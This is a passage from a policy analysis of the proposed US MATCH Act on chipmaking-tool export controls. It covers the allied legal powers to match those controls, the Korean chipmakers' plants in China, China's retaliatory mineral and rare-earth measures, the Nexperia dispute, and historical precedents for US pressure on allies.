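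|---|---|---|
| First US tool rule | 7 October 2022 | 0 |
| Agreement in Washington | 27 January 2023 | 112 |
| Japan's controls on 23 types of tool take effect | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch controls take effect | 1 September 2023 | 329 |
| ASML's remaining licences for newer immersion models end | 1 January 2024 | 451 |
| Dutch government adds the NXT:1980i and a similar model | September 2024 | About 700 |

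Japan took 177 days after the agreement to bring its controls into force, and the Netherlands took 217. The June text of the MATCH Act gives allies 240 days. At the 2023 pace, Japan would have to agree on terms within 63 days of enactment and the Netherlands within 23. Both could move faster this time by amending existing rules, but they would also have to cover more goods.

Chinese plants used the delay to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. Some of these sales were old orders that ASML could fill because other customers had postponed theirs, so the delay explains only part of the increase.

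Even then, CSIS notes, the allied controls "did not entirely align" with the American ones. They largely omitted servicing, most components, and ordinary tools for advanced plants.

### What allied laws allow

Allied governments can add tools to their control lists fairly easily. For example, according to a May 2025 briefing by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the government published a set of additions on 28 March and brought them into force 61 days later. The change needed only an order under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, not a new law.

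Allied governments would find it harder to match the US end-use rules. Those rules can cover an ordinary valve because it is going to an advanced chip plant, whereas allied rules on ordinary goods mostly cover those intended for weapons.

| Government | Power to list more tools | Power over ordinary goods going to a chip plant |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Can add goods by national regulation, on grounds of public security, under the EU's dual-use law | EU end-use rules cover mainly weapons and military uses, so a rule for chip plants would probably need a new national measure |
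| Germany | Can add goods to its national list, as it did for some chip technology in 2024 | Same EU limits as the Netherlands |
| Japan | Can add goods by order | End-use rules depend on a link to weapons, but the cabinet can approve broader bans, as it has for Russia |
| South Korea | Can add goods under its Foreign Trade Act | Can require licences for unlisted goods with a possible link to weapons; used this for more than a thousand types of goods going to Russia and Belarus |

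The Commission cannot fill the gap for the EU, because national governments issue export licences. The EU could adopt a broad ban like its sanctions on Russia, but all 27 members would have to agree.

Servicing raises a separate legal problem. A Dutch engineer who sends a controlled repair manual to China is exporting technology and already needs a licence, but a local employee who replaces a worn seal with a part from a Chinese warehouse may not be exporting anything. To match the US rule, the Netherlands and Japan would need to control the work itself, which may require new legislation. The House letter of February 2026 and the MATCH Act treat this mainly as a question of political will and so underestimate the legal work involved.

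### Bargaining, blocking laws and replacing American parts

An ally that didn't want to match US controls in full could ask the United States not to enforce the act strictly. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said his government will try this if it can't stop the bill, according to CNews, a Russian technology site citing Reuters. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told EU ministers that he would keep talking but that the initiative came from Congress.

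Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to have some discretion over how strictly it applies the act. It could, for example, interpret the "same practical effect" clause leniently. But a later president could reverse that leniency, so ASML would still have to plan for strict enforcement.

A blocking law would be a more confrontational response. The EU's 1996 Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them claim damages for losses those laws cause. The Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the statute's list. It last added American laws in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Many European companies left Iran anyway, and EU exports to Iran roughly halved the following year.

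The statute would probably protect ASML even less. ASML would have to choose between breaking European law and risking its supply of American parts, unless the Commission allowed it to comply with the US rules. China has added a third legal risk with decrees adopted in 2026, which, according to IO+, threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

The EU also has an anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, which allows it to impose tariffs or other measures on a country that uses trade threats to change an EU member's policy. The MATCH Act arguably fits that description. But using the law requires the support of at least 15 member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the six countries that backed it have about 46 per cent of the population, and they have only opposed a bill, which is much easier than starting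 a trade dispute with the United States. The French trade minister has said that France won't rush to take a position before Congress acts.

Finally, governments could pay companies to develop replacements for American parts. This would take years, so it makes more sense as insurance against a cutoff of components than as a response to a 2027 deadline.

### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

South Korea is in a different position because its two largest chipmakers own plants in China that the controls could damage. Samsung has a plant in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has one in Wuxi and a flash memory plant in Dalian that it bought from Intel. According to industry estimates, the Xi'an plant makes roughly 40 per cent of Samsung's flash memory, and the Wuxi plant makes roughly the same share of SK Hynix's DRAM.

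The United States has changed the terms for these plants several times:

- **October 2022:** BIS gave both companies a one-year authorisation to keep bringing in tools that the new rules restricted.
- **October 2023:** It replaced this with "validated end-user" status, which had no end date and let suppliers ship approved items without separate licences. EUV machines remained off limits.
- **August 2025:** BIS announced that it would end this status on 31 December. It said it would license goods to keep the plants running but not to expand them or upgrade their technology, and it expected 1,000 more licence applications a year.
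- **December 2025:** According to Reuters, the US government approved a year's worth of tool shipments for 2026, which spared the companies from applying for each one.

The 2026 approval covered only one year, so the companies' plans for 2027 depend on another US decision, but a memory plant takes years to pay for itself. The controls cost the Korean companies money even when BIS approves every spare part, because a plant that can't upgrade gradually loses value as newer chips store more data on each wafer.

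The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned plants, including these sites, from its new restrictions, but it wouldn't restore the lost status. Ko (2026), writing in Korean for the news site Newsway, says the bill could still affect production and upgrades at the plants in China. She also reports the view that the bill would help Samsung and SK Hynix by slowing their Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC.

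This mix of interests may explain why the South Korean government has argued less about sovereignty than the Dutch government has. When BIS withdrew the plants' status in 2025, the South Korean government stressed that the world's chip supply depended on the plants' stable operation. South Korea also has more to gain from matching US controls than one would expect from its memory makers' plants alone, because equivalent controls could free its toolmakers from some US licence requirements.

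### Gallium, germanium and antimony

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its export controls on chipmaking tools, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Compound chips for radar and mobile networks use gallium, and infrared lenses and optical fibre use germanium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, and shipments resumed later as officials issued licences.

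China added antimony to its export controls in September 2024. On 3 December, a day after the United States released its new export rules on chipmaking tools and memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produced 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of its mined antimony in 2025, according to the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

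European prices of gallium and germanium roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, but buyers need only small quantities, so the wider damage was limited. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would reduce US output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of GDP. Traders also got round China's export ban. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, far more than usual.

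### A Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule

In October 2025 China announced a rule on foreign goods that closely resembles the American ones. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the products were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. China would review sales case by case if they were for making or testing logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers.

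China's threshold was 0.1 per cent of a product's value, 250 times stricter than the general US threshold of 25 per cent for sales to China. A $60 million ASML scanner would have reached China's threshold with $60,000 of Chinese rare-earth materials, which ASML's suppliers use in magnets and optics. China could then have held up the scanner's sale from the Netherlands to TSMC or Intel.

This is a problem for the American argument about inputs. If the use of American technology gives the United States jurisdiction over a Dutch sale, it is hard to see why the use of Chinese rare earths would not give China jurisdiction too. The United States can reply that its aims are better or that its rules apply to fewer products, but neither reply addresses jurisdiction. Allied governments that object to both sets of rules are more consistent.

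The rule had no measured effect because China suspended it on 7 November 2025, before the 0.1 per cent test was due to start. An earlier measure shows what such a rule might do. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China required licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week and Suzuki suspended production of a small car in Japan, although neither US nor Japanese chip controls had prompted the measure. Magnet exports had recovered by August.

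### The Nexperia dispute

The most damaging case for the Netherlands involved Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips carmakers buy by the billion. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the Entity List since December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. Court documents show that US officials had already told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to gain an exemption.

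On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing serious management failures and a risk that production would leave Europe. A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 per cent of its chips.

Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and estimated the lost operating profit at about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion). China began to exempt civilian shipments in November, after its truce with Washington, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations remained in conflict into 2026.

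China was responding to a Dutch decision, so this was not simply retaliation against US controls. But a US rule applied to a company in the Netherlands, the Dutch government acted partly under American pressure, and China then punished the Netherlands. Other allied governments could face the same sequence under the MATCH Act. Reiners expects China to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing Chinese machines.

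### Measures against Japan

China has also put heavy pressure on Japan since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about a possible conflict over Taiwan in November 2025. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On 29 June it restricted exports to 40 more Japanese organisations, according to Hsiao's *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (2026). TechNews (2026, in Chinese) reports that exporters may not send dual-use goods to 20 of them and must submit a risk assessment before supplying the other 20.

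In September China imposed an antidumping measure on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip plants use to coat wafers. Jiji Press' *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan* reports that importers buying from Shin-Etsu, one of the gas's Japanese makers, must pay a deposit of 99.2 per cent, or $992,000 on a $1 million order. Akazawa said that export curbs aimed only at Japan go against international trade practice, and the Japanese government said it would assess the antidumping measure's impact.

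Neither measure was a response to a Japanese chip control, so they offer little evidence of how China would respond to one. They show that China already has the lists and licensing staff to act against a single ally. Japan has taken the risk seriously for some time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Toyota had privately warned officials that new chip controls could lead China to cut off mineral supplies.

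China's export restrictions, like American ones, can encourage the countries they target to develop other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian supplier and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 to about 60 per cent. That took more than a decade, and Japan still depends heavily on China for the heavier elements.

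### What applies after November 2026

China extended two sets of suspensions in November 2026, each for about two months. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) stresses that the suspensions cover only some restrictions. The list of rare earths below comes from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a blog post that cites S&P Global.

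| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony, all destinations | In force |
| Ban on selling these metals to the United States | Suspended through 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 controls on five more rare earths, processing technology, battery materials and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
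| Export ban on Nexperia's Chinese operations | Eased for civilian shipments since November 2025 |
| Dual-use restrictions on Japan and deposits on dichlorosilane | No relief announced |

If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, China could respond within weeks by letting the suspensions lapse. Allied companies would then face the October 2025 rule about seven months before the act required the United States to decide on their governments' controls. But China also has reasons to extend the truce, including a planned US tariff of 20 per cent and a meeting between the two presidents at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

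### Whether pressure brings alignment

The United States has often pressed allies successfully for export controls. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to stop the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC. The most useful precedent for the act came in late 2023, when the United States applied a zero threshold for American content to certain sales of the NXT:1980i, a Dutch machine. About ten months later the Dutch government put the machine on its own control list, partly to regain authority over it.

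A harsher example dates from 1987, when the United States learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress threatened to ban Toshiba's products, and within months Japan had raised the penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. The subsidiary had broken Japanese law, though, so Japan only had to enforce a rule it already accepted.

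In the 1982 pipeline dispute, by contrast, Britain and France joined the Dutch court in telling companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions after five months. His order had interfered with contracts that European companies had already signed. The MATCH Act's servicing rule would also interfere with ASML's existing contracts to maintain machines in China, while a ban on future sales would not. US pressure is therefore more likely to get allies to add tools to their control lists than to agree on a common servicing policy.

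These cases give only limited support to the claim that coercion damages later cooperation. The Western allies tightened their joint controls on the Soviet bloc in the years after the pipeline dispute. But they depended on the United States to protect them from the Soviet Union, which bought few of their advanced machines. China is a much larger customer. Reiners argues that European governments have become tougher on China but don't share the American interest in weakening its AI companies, and that American pressure would strengthen politicians who distrust the United States.

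Cooperation matters most where controls depend on information. An ally acting under threat can still add a scanner to its control list and enforce the control by checking a few large shipments. To enforce an end-use rule, its officials must investigate buyers, share intelligence and question their country's companies, and a resentful government can do all of this slowly without breaking any promise. The act's deadline would probably get allies to match US tool controls sooner, but it would do much less for the rules on components and servicing.

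An ally that matched US controls could also lose its Chinese sales and suffer retaliation, and the United States could then make a separate truce with China, as it did when it suspended the Affiliates Rule. ChinaTalk notes that the Senate's version of the act emphasizes positive incentives more than the House's does. A promise to include allies' mineral supplies in any future truce might be the most valuable incentive the United States could offer.
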